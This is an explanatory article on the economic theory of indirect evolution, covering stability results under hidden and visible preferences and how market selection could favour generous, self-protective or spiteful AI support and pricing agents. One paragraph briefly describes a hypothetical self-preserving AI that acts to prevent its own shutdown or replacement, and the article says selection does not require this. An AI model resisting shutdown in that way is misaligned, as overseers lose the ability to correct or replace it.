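# Indirect evolution of preferences and the market selection of AI agent dispositions

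## Preferences that guide agents and payoffs that select them

Indirect evolution is an economic approach to explaining where preferences come from. People or firms act on the preferences they have, and the resulting material gains and losses determine which preferences become more common. Economists developed the approach mainly to explain why people are often fair, trusting or vengeful even when this leaves them materially worse off. It is also relevant to AI agents, which are programs, usually built on a language model, that companies use to answer customers or bargain with other programs.

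Suppose two online shops sell the same headphones at the same price, and each runs an AI support agent. A customer writes that her pair arrived broken, but she has no photograph and has thrown away the box. The first shop's agent refunds her anyway, while the second shop's agent asks for proof and refuses when she has none. Some customers who make such claims are lying, so the first shop loses money that the second keeps. But the second shop also turns away honest customers who might have bought again. Which agent will still be in use in two years?

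The *developer* trains the model, and the *deployer* (here, the shop) uses an agent built on it and bears the gains and losses. The *counterpart* is the person or agent that the deployer's agent deals with. A *generous* agent gives its counterpart more than would maximize its deployer's immediate payoff, as the first shop's agent does. A *self-protective* agent guards its deployer's payoff against exploitation.

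Both are examples of a *disposition*, a stable tendency to choose in a certain way, described as if the agent maximised some preference. Alger (2022), in *Evolutionarily stable preferences*, points out that economists do not take the maximising literally and use a preference function as a mathematical tool for describing which option an individual picks. We can therefore give a refund agent a preference function without taking a position on whether it wants anything.

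### A game with four payoffs

In economics, a game is any situation in which each party's result depends on the others' choices as well as its own. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of choices in which no party would prefer to change its own choice while the others keep theirs. The best-known game is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two parties each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets a higher payoff by defecting, whatever the other does, but when both defect, both end up worse off than if both had cooperated.

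The version below has payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The third column gives the *material payoff*, the objective gain, such as profit, that determines which dispositions spread. Biologists would call it fitness. The last column gives the *subjective preference* of one kind of agent, the *conditional cooperator*.

| Own choice | Counterpart's choice | Material payoff | Value to a conditional cooperator |
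|---|---|---|---|
| Defect | Cooperate | 5 | 5 |
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 3 | 6 |
| Defect | Defect | 1 | 1 |
| Cooperate | Defect | 0 | 0 |

In the refund case, the customer cooperates by claiming only for real faults, and the agent cooperates by paying without asking for proof. This case fits the table only loosely, because a shop and a customer are in different positions. Two purchasing agents from different firms, each deciding whether to report its stock honestly, would fit better.

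An agent whose preferences match the material payoffs always defects. The literature calls this type *Homo oeconomicus*, and this report calls it a payoff maximiser. A conditional cooperator differs only in valuing mutual cooperation at 6 instead of 3. If it thinks its counterpart will cooperate with probability *p*, it values cooperating at 6*p* and defecting at 5*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 4*p* + 1, so it prefers to cooperate when *p* is above one half. Two conditional cooperators therefore have one equilibrium in which both cooperate and another in which both defect, and which one they reach depends on what each expects. A conditional cooperator defects if it knows its counterpart is a payoff maximiser.

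### Entrants and shares

Extending the theory from one encounter to a market requires a rule for which types spread. Evolutionary game theory began with a thought experiment that the biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price published in 1973. A small group of entrants joins a large population whose members all behave in a different way from the entrants, and individuals meet at random. The resident behaviour is *evolutionarily stable* if it earns more on average than any such entrant behaviour, as long as the entrants are rare enough.

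In the running game, let ε be the entrants' share of the population. If residents defect and entrants cooperate, residents earn 1(1 − ε) + 5ε, or 1 + 4ε, while entrants earn only 3ε. Residents earn more for every ε, so defection is stable. If residents cooperate and entrants defect, residents earn 3(1 − ε) while entrants earn 5(1 − ε) + ε. Entrants now earn more for every ε, so a fixed habit of cooperation is not stable.

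*Replicator dynamics* are equations that describe how each type's share of the population changes over time. If *x* is a type's share, its rate of change is *x* times the difference between the type's payoff and the population's average payoff. The share therefore grows when the type earns more than average and shrinks when it earns less, and a larger difference makes it change faster.

### The loop

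In indirect evolution the types are preferences, which affect success through the behaviour they produce. Berninghaus, Güth and Kliemt, in *From Teleology to Evolution*, say that the subjective payoff drives choice and the objective payoff drives selection. Their example is a trust game in which a first player can keep a safe amount or trust a second player, who then either rewards the trust and earns *r* (a number below 1) or exploits it and earns 1. They add a "conscience" term *m*, which lowers the second player's subjective payoff from exploiting, so the second player rewards trust if *m* is larger than 1 − *r*. To find out how well each type does, they work out everyone's choices with *m* included, then set *m* to zero when calculating the payoffs, because a bad conscience doesn't reduce the material payoff.

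In the running game, the same procedure uses the 6 to compute choices and the 3 to count results. For example, a large population might consist of 60 per cent conditional cooperators and 40 per cent payoff maximisers. They meet in random pairs and know these shares, but cannot tell which type they have met.

1. **Preferences.** Each agent ranks the four outcomes by its own column of the table.
2. **Equilibrium behaviour.** Payoff maximisers defect. A conditional cooperator that expects its own kind to cooperate values cooperating at 0.6 × 6 = 3.6 and defecting at 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4, so it cooperates. (Universal defection is an equilibrium too; suppose the population is in the friendlier one.)
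3. **Material payoffs.** Conditional cooperators actually earn 0.6 × 3 = 1.8. Payoff maximisers earn 3.4. The average is 2.44.
4. **Changed shares.** The conditional cooperators' share falls, at a rate of 0.6 × (2.44 − 1.8), or about 0.38 per unit of time. The new shares change what each agent can expect, and the loop starts again from the second step.

Unlike in simpler models, conditional cooperators stop cooperating once their share drops below one half, because they no longer expect enough cooperation in return. Everyone then defects and earns 1, so the shares stop changing while almost half the population still prefers mutual cooperation.

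If agents instead inherit the strategy itself, a cooperator cooperates no matter what. Alger and Weibull call this strategy evolution in their 2018 survey, *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation*. When a share *x* of the population cooperates, each cooperator earns 3*x* and each defector earns 4*x* + 1, which is always more, so the share of cooperators falls towards zero. More generally, Alger and Weibull note that a population playing an evolutionarily stable strategy behaves exactly as payoff maximisers would. A model of inherited strategies therefore cannot show a lasting departure from material self-interest, at least when agents meet at random. Inherited preferences allow one, because an agent and its counterpart can each respond to what they learn about the other.

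Berninghaus and his co-authors treat the choice between the two kinds of model as a question of fact. They analyze versions of their trust game that range from one in which players rationally choose even their own conscience to one in which blind selection fixes everything. The basic results they find are similar in kind, but the explanations differ. If the agents in question do look ahead and choose, a model that leaves this out may still predict the right result, but its explanation will be wrong.

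The test for stability also applies to preferences, except that the analyst compares average material payoffs when everyone is already playing an equilibrium. Under Alger and Weibull's demanding definition, a resident preference is stable against an entrant only if it earns strictly more than the entrant in every equilibrium the two types could reach, as long as the entrants are few. It is unstable if some entrant earns more in even one equilibrium, however few the entrants are, and some preferences are neither stable nor unstable.

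All this assumes that behaviour settles into equilibrium faster than the shares of the types change. Otherwise the payoffs in the third step would come from half-learned behaviour and could favour a different type. The assumption is easy to accept for people, who learn how to deal with their neighbours in far less time than a population's tastes take to shift. For the shops, it would mean that agents and customers get used to each other well before either shop reconsiders its choice of agent. Whether deployed AI agents satisfy the assumption is an open question.

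### Where the idea came from

The claim that markets select among ways of behaving is older than this mathematics. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, Alchian (1950) argued that firms cannot maximise profit when the future is uncertain, but that for many purposes this makes no difference, because the firms that survive are the ones that make a profit, whatever anybody intended. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, with petrol stations along only one of them. An observer who knows which road has the petrol stations can predict where travellers will still be driving later, though no traveller planned it. To survive, a firm has to do better than its actual competitors, even if a better firm is possible.

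Alchian argued that firms copy whatever successful firms appear to have in common, often without knowing which feature caused the success. An agent's disposition could therefore spread among the shops because it came with a good returns policy. He also argued that luck matters a great deal, borrowing an example from the mathematician Émile Borel in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins. Each pair plays until the winner of the first toss is back level with the other player. At one toss a second, eight hours a day, about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years. Similarly, if one of the two support agents is still in use in two years, that alone proves little about its disposition.

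Milton Friedman made a related argument in 1953. Whatever determines a firm's decisions, he wrote, the firm will prosper and gain the means to expand when they happen to match what a well-informed maximiser would do, and will lose resources when they do not. He concluded that economists could keep treating firms as if they maximised returns. Sidney Winter later objected that Alchian's argument did not explain how successful behaviour is preserved and copied, and that selection is weak where competition is weak. Both objections apply equally to AI agents.

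Market selection may not work against generosity, though it first appears to, and the reason comes from the study of bargaining. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling looks back on his 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict* and quotes its central idea: "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". An army that burns the bridges behind it cannot retreat, and an enemy who sees this may decide not to attack. The army gains from having fewer options only because the enemy knows it cannot retreat. Applied to dispositions, this is the *commitment effect*, the gain an agent makes because its known disposition changes what the counterpart does.

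Schelling's examples are mostly tactics, but Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, applied the idea to people's tastes. Someone who blushes when lying is worse off at that moment, but can benefit greatly from being known as a blusher in dealings that require trust. In Frank's account, a conscience binds its owner to do things that will look unattractive when the time comes, and others are more willing to deal with such a person.

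Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari gave the approach its influential formal treatment in 1992. They asked which preferences would be evolutionarily stable, rather than taking preferences as given. In a simple two-player game, they found that a preference for reciprocity was stable when players knew each other's preferences. In *An Evolutionary Approach to Explaining Cooperative Behavior by Reciprocal Incentives*, Güth (1995) studied a hostile form of reciprocity, the urge to harm someone who has already done harm, when it is too late to prevent that harm. He showed that entrants with this urge can have greater reproductive success. Güth and Hartmut Kliemt introduced the name "indirect evolution" in a 1998 paper, where they showed that trustworthiness may be stable if others can observe it.

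### Whose payoff counts

In most of these models, the individual who has the preference also collects the payoff, but the payoff from an AI support agent's choices goes to the shop that deploys it. When the agent grants a doubtful refund, the shop loses the money and gains from any later sale to a grateful customer. Selection therefore depends on the deployer's payoff. A shop that does well out of its agent keeps it and may use it for more of its business, and other shops may copy the choice. This is close to what Alger and Weibull call cultural transmission, where success means leaving cultural rather than biological offspring. The customer's gain affects selection only to the extent that it changes the customer's behavior in ways that affect the shop's profits.

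Alchian distinguished the chance that a type of behaviour survives once somebody tries it from the chance that anybody tries it at all. Developers strongly influence whether a behaviour gets tried, because a shop can deploy only the dispositions that the available models and its own instructions to them can produce. An agent that would have made more money than either agent in the example has no effect on the market if nobody builds it.

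This also means that a self-protective agent differs from a self-preserving one. The agent that refuses the refund protects the shop's money. A self-preserving AI would act to prevent its own shutdown or replacement, and it could do that while granting every refund request. Selection among deployed agents doesn't require a drive for self-preservation. In Alchian's example, the leaves that happen to get more light grow faster, so plants grow on the sunny side of a building without wanting to be there.

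## When counterparts cannot see an agent's disposition

A customer chatting with a shop's support agent for the first time cannot know whether it will refund her without proof. She may know roughly how such agents usually behave, but she will treat this one like any other until it makes its decision. The case against generous agents is strongest under this condition, which economists call *incomplete information* about preferences.

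### The argument from selection

The argument has four premises:

1. Material payoffs decide which agents spread. Deployers keep and copy the agents that earn them more, whatever those agents prefer.
2. Counterparts cannot react to a disposition they cannot see. They may know what share of all agents is generous, but they have to treat each agent as a random draw from the population.
3. Matching is random, so generous agents meet each other no more often than anyone else meets them.
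4. The population is large, so a few agents of a new type barely change what the others do or earn.

It concludes that agents that maximise material payoff win.

A disposition affects the deployer's payoff by changing what the agent does, and it may also change what the counterpart does, which is the commitment effect. Premise 2 removes the commitment effect, so the agent is choosing against behaviour it cannot influence, and no disposition can do better at that than one that maximises the deployer's payoff. A rare entrant is therefore much like a shop choosing the cheapest courier from a price list. In their survey, Alger and Weibull treat such isolated decisions as the easiest case for payoff maximisers, which earn more there than any type that chooses differently. Premises 3 and 4 rule out two other ways to gain: meeting mostly agents with the same disposition and, where competitors are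 few, lowering a rival's payoff.

Generosity can still do some good when nobody can see it in advance, but the benefit goes to everyone. If many shops run generous agents, customers come to expect refunds and buy more freely from all shops, including the strict ones, even though the generous shops pay for the refunds.

The running game has the same problem. When a share *x* of agents cooperates, defectors earn an average of 1 + 4*x* and cooperators earn 3*x*, a difference of 1 + *x*.

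| Share that cooperates | Cooperators earn | Defectors earn | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.7 | 4.6 | 1.9 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| 10% | 0.3 | 1.4 | 1.1 |

Defectors always earn more than cooperators, and the gap is widest when almost everyone cooperates, because each additional ten percentage points of cooperation add 0.3 to a cooperator's payoff and 0.4 to a defector's. Defectors earn almost 5 while they are rare, but only 1 once they have taken over, which is less than the 3 that everybody earned when everybody cooperated. Selection depends on relative payoffs, so it can lower the payoff of every agent in the market.

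### The general results

Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya proved a general version in 2007 for games with two players and a finite number of choices. They allowed an agent to attach any value to each outcome, so the conditional cooperator with its 6 is one type among infinitely many. As Alger and Weibull explain, a population is stable in this model only if all its types earn the same on average and a small group of entrants can neither earn more than the residents nor push them into very different behaviour.

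The theorem shows that if preferences are unobservable, behaviour in a stable population must be a Nash equilibrium of the material game, the game whose payoffs drive selection. Conversely, every *strict* equilibrium in which both players make the same choice can be stable. An equilibrium is strict if any player who switched alone would earn less.

The first half has a short proof. Suppose that behaviour in the population is not a Nash equilibrium of the material game. Then some choice earns more against that behaviour than the residents earn on average. Because every preference is possible, some type of agent prefers this choice whatever its counterpart does. If a few such agents enter, counterparts cannot tell them from residents. The entrants therefore earn more than the residents, provided the residents behave much as before. A drastic change in the residents' behaviour also counts as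 instability. In a population of cooperators, for example, the entrants are agents that always defect. When they make up one per cent of the population, they earn 4.96 on average, while the residents earn 2.97.

The proof of the second half starts with a population of agents that prefer the equilibrium choice no matter what. An entrant that makes the same choice earns the same as they do, and because the equilibrium is strict, one that chooses differently earns less as long as entrants are rare. The theorem does not settle what happens in equilibria that are not strict, where a different choice would do equally well.

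Two earlier articles, published in the same 2001 issue of the *Journal of Economic Theory*, had supported the same conclusion. In the discussion paper behind one of them, *Nash Equilibrium and the Evolution of Preferences*, Ely and Yilankaya (1997) found that the overall pattern of play must be a Nash equilibrium of the material game. Under weak extra assumptions about the selection process, it must also be a perfect equilibrium, one that survives occasional mistakes by players.

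The other, *On the Evolution of Individualistic Preferences* (Ok and Vega-Redondo, 2001), studied a society that splits into groups to interact, where types that earned higher payoffs grew faster. Individualistic preferences, meaning concern only for one's own material payoff, were locally stable in essentially any standard environment, so the population returned to them after small disturbances. In a large set of environments they were also globally stable, so the population moved towards them from other starting mixes too. Both findings require many groups.

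Alger and Weibull (2012), in *Homo Moralis*, point out that Ok and Vega-Redondo model a finite population in which more than two individuals may interact at once, while Dekel and his co-authors model an infinite population that meets in pairs. Given these differences, the models' shared conclusion is unlikely to depend on a detail of any one of them. But they all assume random matching, so their agreement is not evidence about markets where matching is not random.

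Alger and Weibull's own result is stronger because it identifies a preference that can last, whereas Dekel and his co-authors identify the behaviour that can last. Alger and Weibull allow all continuous preferences, and choices that vary by degree, such as how much of the price to refund. Under random matching with hidden preferences, payoff maximisers are stable against every *behaviourally distinct* type, and every such type is unstable. A type is behaviourally distinct if, when everyone else behaves as payoff maximisers do among themselves, it never makes a choice that a payoff maximiser could have made.

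The proof again uses rare entrants. Because preferences and payoffs are continuous, a few entrants shift the residents' behaviour only slightly, so it is enough to compare payoffs in the limit where every counterpart is a resident. Payoff maximisers play a best reply to one another in material terms, so an entrant that behaves differently must earn less. If the residents are instead of a behaviourally distinct type, their behaviour is not a best reply to itself, and an entrant that plays the best reply to it earns more.

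A public-good example in *Homo Moralis* shows how strong the selection is. Suppose two firms' agents each put effort into correcting a shared product catalogue. In the simplest version of the formula, an agent that contributes *y* while its counterpart contributes *x* earns *x* + *y* − *y*²/2. A payoff maximiser contributes 1 whatever its counterpart does, and earns 1.5 when matched with another payoff maximiser. If both agents contributed 2, each would earn 2. But a lone entrant that contributes 2 among payoff maximisers earns only 1, and a lone payoff maximiser among agents that contribute 2 earns 2.5.

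However, an agent that contributes only a little more than 1 loses very little. If it gives *d* more than the payoff maximiser, it earns *d*²/2 less, which is 0.5 when *d* is 1 but only 0.005 when *d* is 0.1. Under replicator dynamics the speed of change depends on this difference, so for given shares, agents with *d* = 0.1 lose ground a hundred times more slowly than agents with *d* = 1. With a difference this small, luck could easily decide which agent a deployer keeps. This does not show up in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because players can only cooperate or defect, and the payoff gap between the two is always at least 1.

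These results were somewhat disappointing for the theory. *Smart Transformations* (Galeazzi and Franke, 2015) quotes Robson and Samuelson, who wrote in 2011 that indirect evolution with unobservable preferences "leads to no new results". Alger and Weibull likewise show that, if each equilibrium has a unique best reply, selection among hidden preferences produces the same behaviour as selection among inherited strategies. Agents in this setting learn nothing about each other before they choose, so they cannot respond to each other's preferences.

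### Cooperation that pays for itself

Mutual defection is the outcome in the running game because it is the only equilibrium there. In a game with a cooperative strict equilibrium, cooperation can also be stable, even if every agent is a payoff maximiser.

Suppose the agents are purchasing agents that report their stock to each other, and their trading platform fines an agent 3 for lying to a counterpart that reported honestly. Defecting on a cooperator now earns 2 instead of 5, and the other payoffs are unchanged. Mutual cooperation becomes a strict equilibrium, since 3 is more than 2, and mutual defection remains one, since 1 is more than 0. Cooperators still earn 3*x*, but defectors now earn 2*x* + (1 − *x*), or 1 + *x*, so cooperators earn more whenever over half the population cooperates.

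In this new game, a payoff maximiser cooperates if it thinks its counterpart will cooperate with probability above one half. A conditional cooperator follows the same rule in the original game. The fine produces the same behaviour as the unusual preference did, but selection no longer works against that behaviour. So if dispositions are hidden, the rules and payoffs of the market determine whether cooperation can last.

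Stability does not guarantee a good outcome. Alger and Weibull describe a coordination game in which two players earn 2 each if both choose *a*, 1 each if both choose *b*, and nothing if their choices differ. Both *a* and *b* can be stable. Suppose everyone chooses *b* until a share ε of the population is replaced by entrants who always choose *a*. The entrants earn 2ε on average and the residents earn 1 − ε, so the entrants earn less if they make up less than a third of the population. A single deployer that switched from *b* to *a* would therefore lose money.

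### Preferences that make no difference

Selection also removes a preference only if the preference changes behaviour. In the earlier example, conditional cooperators survived once everyone defected because they then acted the same as payoff maximisers. Alger and Weibull's result therefore gives no reason to expect them to disappear. *Homo Moralis* notes that if the range of possible preferences is wide enough, no type is strictly stable, because some other type would always make the same choices and earn the same payoff.

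A market full of defecting agents may therefore still contain many conditional cooperators, none with a reason to cooperate. Their presence could matter if the rules changed. Suppose the platform's fine also lowers the value that a conditional cooperator puts on defecting against a cooperator from 5 to 2. It then values cooperating at 6*p* and defecting at 1 + *p*, so it cooperates if it expects cooperation with a probability above one fifth, whereas a payoff maximiser needs a probability above one half. A market with many conditional cooperators could begin to cooperate on much weaker expectations than a market of payoff maximisers.

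The survival of conditional cooperators does not make a cooperative population safe. If 99 per cent of agents are conditional cooperators that cooperate with each other, a payoff maximiser can enter unnoticed and earn 4.96, just as it could among unconditional cooperators. A conditional cooperator protects its deployer against counterparts it expects to defect, but not against one defector hidden among many cooperators.

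### Agents that misjudge their situation

The results also assume that agents know the game they are playing and have correct expectations about how counterparts behave on average. If they don't, a preference that differs from the material payoff can sometimes do better. Galeazzi and Franke simulated agents playing thousands of random two-choice games with payoffs between 0 and 10. Some agents had no idea what their counterpart would do, so they chose the option whose worst case was least bad. One type judged the worst case by its payoff, and another by regret, meaning how far the choice's payoff falls short of that of the best reply to what the counterpart did.

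Against regret minimisers, other regret minimisers earned 6.63 on average and the payoff type earned 6.46. Galeazzi and Franke also proved that if all agents are this uncertain, regret minimisers are the only stable type among the four they considered, which also included an altruistic and a competitive type. The advantage depends on the uncertainty, because an agent that assigns definite probabilities makes the same choice whether it maximises expected payoff or minimises expected regret.

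This is an exception to the claim that payoff maximisers win, but it doesn't help generous agents in the running game, where defecting is the best reply to either choice. Defecting therefore never causes regret, so a regret minimiser always defects.

Generosity has a better chance of surviving when agents are wrong about the facts. Alger and Weibull mention that other preferences may be stable when individuals misperceive their options or payoffs, even in isolated decisions. Suppose a support agent greatly overestimates how many refund claims are false. If it tries to maximise the shop's profit, it will turn away too many honest customers. A more generous agent with the same wrong estimate could earn the shop more, because its generosity partly offsets the error. A deployer that compared only profits would keep the generous agent, though correcting the estimate would remove its advantage.

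## When counterparts can see an agent's disposition

Two firms' purchasing agents might show each other their instructions before they exchange stock figures. Each would then know the other's disposition before choosing what to do, which economists call *complete information* about preferences. Complete information is enough to make payoff maximisers unstable in most games, even when matching stays random, the population stays large, and material payoffs still determine which agents spread.

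Visibility can help other dispositions in two ways. Agents that share an unusual disposition can recognise and cooperate with each other. A known disposition can also change what others do, which is the commitment effect Schelling described.

### Entrants that recognise each other

Suppose everyone in the running game is a payoff maximiser, so everyone defects and earns 1. Conditional cooperators then enter and make up a share *e* of the population. When a conditional cooperator meets a payoff maximiser, it can see that its counterpart will defect, so it defects too and earns 1. When two conditional cooperators meet, both can cooperate and earn 3. A conditional cooperator's average payoff is therefore 3*e* + 1(1 − *e*) = 1 + 2*e*, while payoff maximisers still earn 1.

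At a share of 60 per cent, conditional cooperators therefore earn 2.2 instead of the 1.8 they earned when dispositions were hidden, and payoff maximisers earn 1 instead of 3.4. Entry is also free of risk here, because if two conditional cooperators expect each other to defect and both do so, they still earn 1, the same as everyone else.

In 1990, the economist Arthur Robson studied this advantage, known as the "secret handshake", for inherited strategies. Entrants cooperate with anyone who gives the sign and defect against everyone else. Cooperators spread slowly at first because they hardly ever meet each other while they are rare. Under replicator dynamics, their share *e* grows at a rate of 2*e*²(1 − *e*), which is about 0.0002 per unit of time when *e* is 1 per cent and 0.25 when it is half. A handful of cooperative agents could easily die out by chance before their advantage had much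 effect.

Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya, whose 2007 theorem about hidden preferences appeared in the previous section, also covered the visible case. They call a strategy *efficient* if no other strategy would give everyone a higher material payoff when everyone plays it. As Alger and Weibull report, they proved two results for games with two players and finitely many choices:

- Behaviour in a stable population must be efficient.
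- If an efficient strategy is also a strict equilibrium of the material game, it can be stable.

The first result follows from the secret handshake argument again. If residents play something inefficient, they could all do better with another strategy. Because the model allows every preference, it includes agents that are indifferent between all outcomes and therefore willing to play anything. A few such agents can copy the residents when they meet residents and play the better strategy with each other. They earn as much as residents do in the first case and more in the second, so the residents' behaviour is not stable. For the second result, suppose that all residents are committed to a strategy that is both efficient and a strict equilibrium. An entrant that behaves differently earns less against residents, and entrants that meet each other cannot earn more than residents do.

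In the previous section's coordination game, a population with hidden dispositions could be stuck at *b*, earning 1 each, even though everyone could have earned 2 by choosing *a*. With visible dispositions, entrants can play *b* with residents and *a* with each other. They then earn 1 + *e* while residents earn 1, so only *a* is stable.

### Which cooperators are stable

Mutual cooperation is efficient in the running game, since no other strategy gives everyone a payoff of 3 when all players use it. But it isn't an equilibrium of the material game, so the second result doesn't apply. Whether cooperation lasts depends on exactly which disposition supports it.

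Unconditional cooperators cannot support cooperation, because they cooperate even with an agent that they can see will defect. Payoff maximisers therefore exploit them just as they do when dispositions are hidden.

The conditional cooperator from the earlier sections is safe against payoff maximisers, but other entrants can exploit it because it requires only a better than even chance of cooperation. Suppose the residents are conditional cooperators, and they know that an entrant cooperates in six dealings out of ten, chosen at random. Six in ten is above their threshold, so they cooperate with the entrant every time. The entrant earns an average of 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 5 = 3.8 per dealing, which is more than the 3 that the residents earn from each other.

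To close this gap, an agent must refuse to cooperate unless its counterpart is certain to cooperate. If we change only the value *v* that a conditional cooperator puts on mutual cooperation, it is willing to cooperate when its counterpart cooperates with probability at least 1/(*v* − 4). This threshold is one half when *v* is 6 and 1 when *v* is 5. Below 5, the agent never cooperates.

| Residents | They cooperate if | A successful entrant | Entrant earns | Residents earn |
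|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperators | always | always defects | 5 | 3 |
| Conditional cooperators, *v* = 6 | cooperation is more likely than not | cooperates 60% of the time | 3.8 | 3 |
| Conditional cooperators, *v* = 5 | cooperation is certain | none | at most 3 | 3 |

No entrant can earn more than 3 against the residents in the last row. They cooperate only with an agent that always cooperates, and such an agent never earns more than 3. Entrants cannot average more than 3 with each other either, because no pair of choices in the game gives two agents a total of more than 6. This holds as long as the residents expect cooperation from each other, since mutual defection is also an equilibrium for them.

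Unconditional cooperators can still enter, because they also earn 3 among these residents. They benefit from the residents' deterrence of payoff maximisers without contributing to it. If their share reaches *u*, a payoff maximiser that enters earns 5*u* + 1(1 − *u*) = 1 + 4*u*, which is more than 3 once *u* is above one half. A market can therefore contain unconditional cooperators and still keep payoff maximisers out, as long as the unconditional cooperators make up less than half of the agents.

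Requiring certainty also makes cooperation fragile. If every agent fails to cooperate one time in a hundred by accident, agents with *v* = 5 value cooperating at 4.95 and defecting at 4.96, and cooperation collapses. A little tolerance solves this and leaves little room for exploitation. An agent with *v* = 5.01 tolerates a failure rate of just under 1 per cent, and an entrant that fully exploits this earns about 3.02. A deployer worried about exploitation would want its agent to tolerate roughly as many failures as honest counterparts produce by accident, and few more.

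### Changing what the counterpart does

The secret handshake needs at least two unusual agents, but the commitment effect can benefit even the first one, because it changes how the residents act. *Is altruism evolutionarily stable?* (Bester and Güth, 1994) compared the success of altruistic and selfish players who interact rationally, and found that the result depends on how one player's action changes the other's incentives. Actions are *strategic complements* if doing more makes the other player want to do more, and *strategic substitutes* if it makes the other player want to do less.

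In their model, as Alger and Weibull set it out, an agent that chooses *x* while its counterpart chooses *y* earns (*b* − *x*)*x* + *cxy*, where *b* is positive and *c* lies between −1 and 1. This formula fits price competition well. Suppose two shops sell similar headphones and each uses an agent to set its price. If one shop charges *x* and the other charges *y*, the first sells 1 − *x* + *y*/2 units, because some customers leave whichever shop is more expensive. Ignoring costs, it earns *x*(1 − *x* + *y*/2), which is the formula with *b* = 1 and *c* = 0.5. Prices are complements here, since a shop wants to charge more when its rival does.

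Let *w* be the weight that an agent puts on its counterpart's payoff, relative to a weight of 1 on its own. A payoff maximiser has *w* = 0, and an altruist has *w* > 0. A spiteful agent, which would give up some of its own payoff to lower its counterpart's, has *w* < 0. We can find the stable weight in three steps.

1. **How agents respond.** An agent with weight *w* picks the *x* that maximises its own payoff plus *w* times its counterpart's. At that point *b* − 2*x* + *c*(1 + *w*)*y* = 0, so *x* = [*b* + *c*(1 + *w*)*y*]/2. If its counterpart's price rises by 1, it raises its own by *c*(1 + *w*)/2.
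2. **What would pay an entrant best.** A rare entrant nearly always meets residents, and they respond to it in this way. Each unit by which the entrant raises its price therefore brings it an extra *cx* × *c*(1 + *w*)/2 through the resident's response. The price that earns it most satisfies *b* − 2*x* + *cy* + *cx* × *c*(1 + *w*)/2 = 0.
3. **Which disposition picks that price.** An entrant with weight *v* picks its price where *b* − 2*x* + *cy* + *vcy* = 0. The two conditions agree if *vy* = *x* × *c*(1 + *w*)/2. Residents are stable when the best entrant is one exactly like them, so that *v* = *w* and *x* = *y*. This gives *w* = *c*(1 + *w*)/2, and hence *w* = *c*/(2 − *c*).

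If the two weights are scaled to add up to 1, the weight on the agent's own payoff is 1/(1 + *w*), or 1 − *c*/2, which is how Alger and Weibull give the result. They also state the relative weight as *c*/2, but that doesn't match their formula. Cheikbossian and Peña (2026), in *Evolutionary branching of social preferences in a public good provision game*, derive *c*/(2 − *c*) from the same model, using a different letter for *c*. They add that gradual selection takes a population to this weight when *c* is between −1 and 1, which matters because a population might never reach a weight that could resist entrants.

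With *c* = 0.5, the stable weight is one third:

| Encounter | Own price | Counterpart's price | Own payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two payoff maximisers | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.444 |
| Altruist (*w* = 1/3) with a payoff maximiser that knows its disposition | 0.727 | 0.682 | 0.446 |
| Altruist with a payoff maximiser that doesn't know its disposition | 0.722 | 0.667 | 0.441 |
| Two altruists | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.469 |

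The altruist charges more than the price that would maximise its own profit given its rival's current price, so it loses some sales. But the rival sees that its competitor is soft and raises its own price from 0.667 to 0.682, which is worth more to the altruist than the lost sales. If the rival can't see the altruist's disposition, the altruist earns less than a payoff maximiser.

The payoff maximiser in this encounter earns 0.465, so it gains more from the altruist's disposition than the altruist does. But altruists earn more on average, whatever their share of the population. When altruists are rare, payoff maximisers hardly ever meet one and average about 0.444. Once altruists are common, they earn 0.469 from each other, while a payoff maximiser earns only 0.465 from them.

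They would earn even more if they were more altruistic. If both agents weighted the other's payoff as heavily as their own, each would charge 1 and earn 0.5, the most that two equal prices can yield. But a payoff maximiser that entered such a population would earn more, 0.510. At the stable weight of one third, agents therefore earn less than they could. This is consistent with the efficiency result of Dekel and his co-authors, who allow every possible preference. Bester and Güth's agents can differ only in how much they care about each other's payoffs, so they cannot treat their own kind completely differently from everyone else.

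Generosity towards a counterpart can be bad for other people. In this example the counterpart is a competitor, and the shops' customers pay 0.75 for headphones that would otherwise have cost 0.667.

### When it pays to be known as tough

By the same formula, spite is stable when *c* is negative. Suppose the two shops' agents choose how many units to sell instead of what to charge, and the first shop can get a price of 1 − *x* − *y*/2 for its headphones, so *b* = 1 and *c* = −0.5. Quantities are substitutes, because a shop wants to sell less when its rival sells more. The stable weight is −0.5/2.5, or −0.2.

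Two payoff maximisers sell 0.4 units each and earn 0.160 each. If a spiteful entrant that puts a weight of −0.2 on its rival's payoff replaces one of them, it sells 0.421 units, its rival cuts back to 0.395, and the entrant earns 0.161. When both sellers are spiteful, neither cuts back, and each earns 0.156, less than two payoff maximisers would. Customers gain this time, since the price falls from 0.4 to 0.375.

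Bester and Güth did not let weights go below zero, so they missed this case and concluded that self-interest was stable whenever *c* was negative. Friedel Bolle and Alex Possajennikov corrected this in 2000. Possajennikov, in *On Evolutionary Stability of Spiteful Preferences*, found that spite is stable for a large set of parameters.

Deployers might also reach this outcome deliberately. In a 1987 model by Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd, which Alger and Weibull compare with preference evolution, the owners of two competing firms each decide what their manager should maximise, and each manager knows the other's contract. Suppose the firms sell an identical product at a price of 10 minus their total output, and each unit costs 5 to make. If both managers maximise profit, each firm earns 2.78. If one owner has her manager maximise a mixture of 80 per cent profit and 20 per cent sales revenue,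 that manager produces more and the rival produces less, so her firm earns 3.11 and the rival firm earns 1.78. If both owners do this, each firm earns 2.

These four profits form a Prisoner's Dilemma between the owners. Each does better by making her manager aggressive, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if neither had done so. The mixture of 80 and 20 per cent is the model's equilibrium at these numbers. Alger and Weibull take this as a reason for caution about Friedman's claim that surviving firms behave like profit maximisers, since the managers of successful firms may be pursuing something else. For the owner of an AI agent, the equivalent of the contract would be an instruction that rivals can read and believe.

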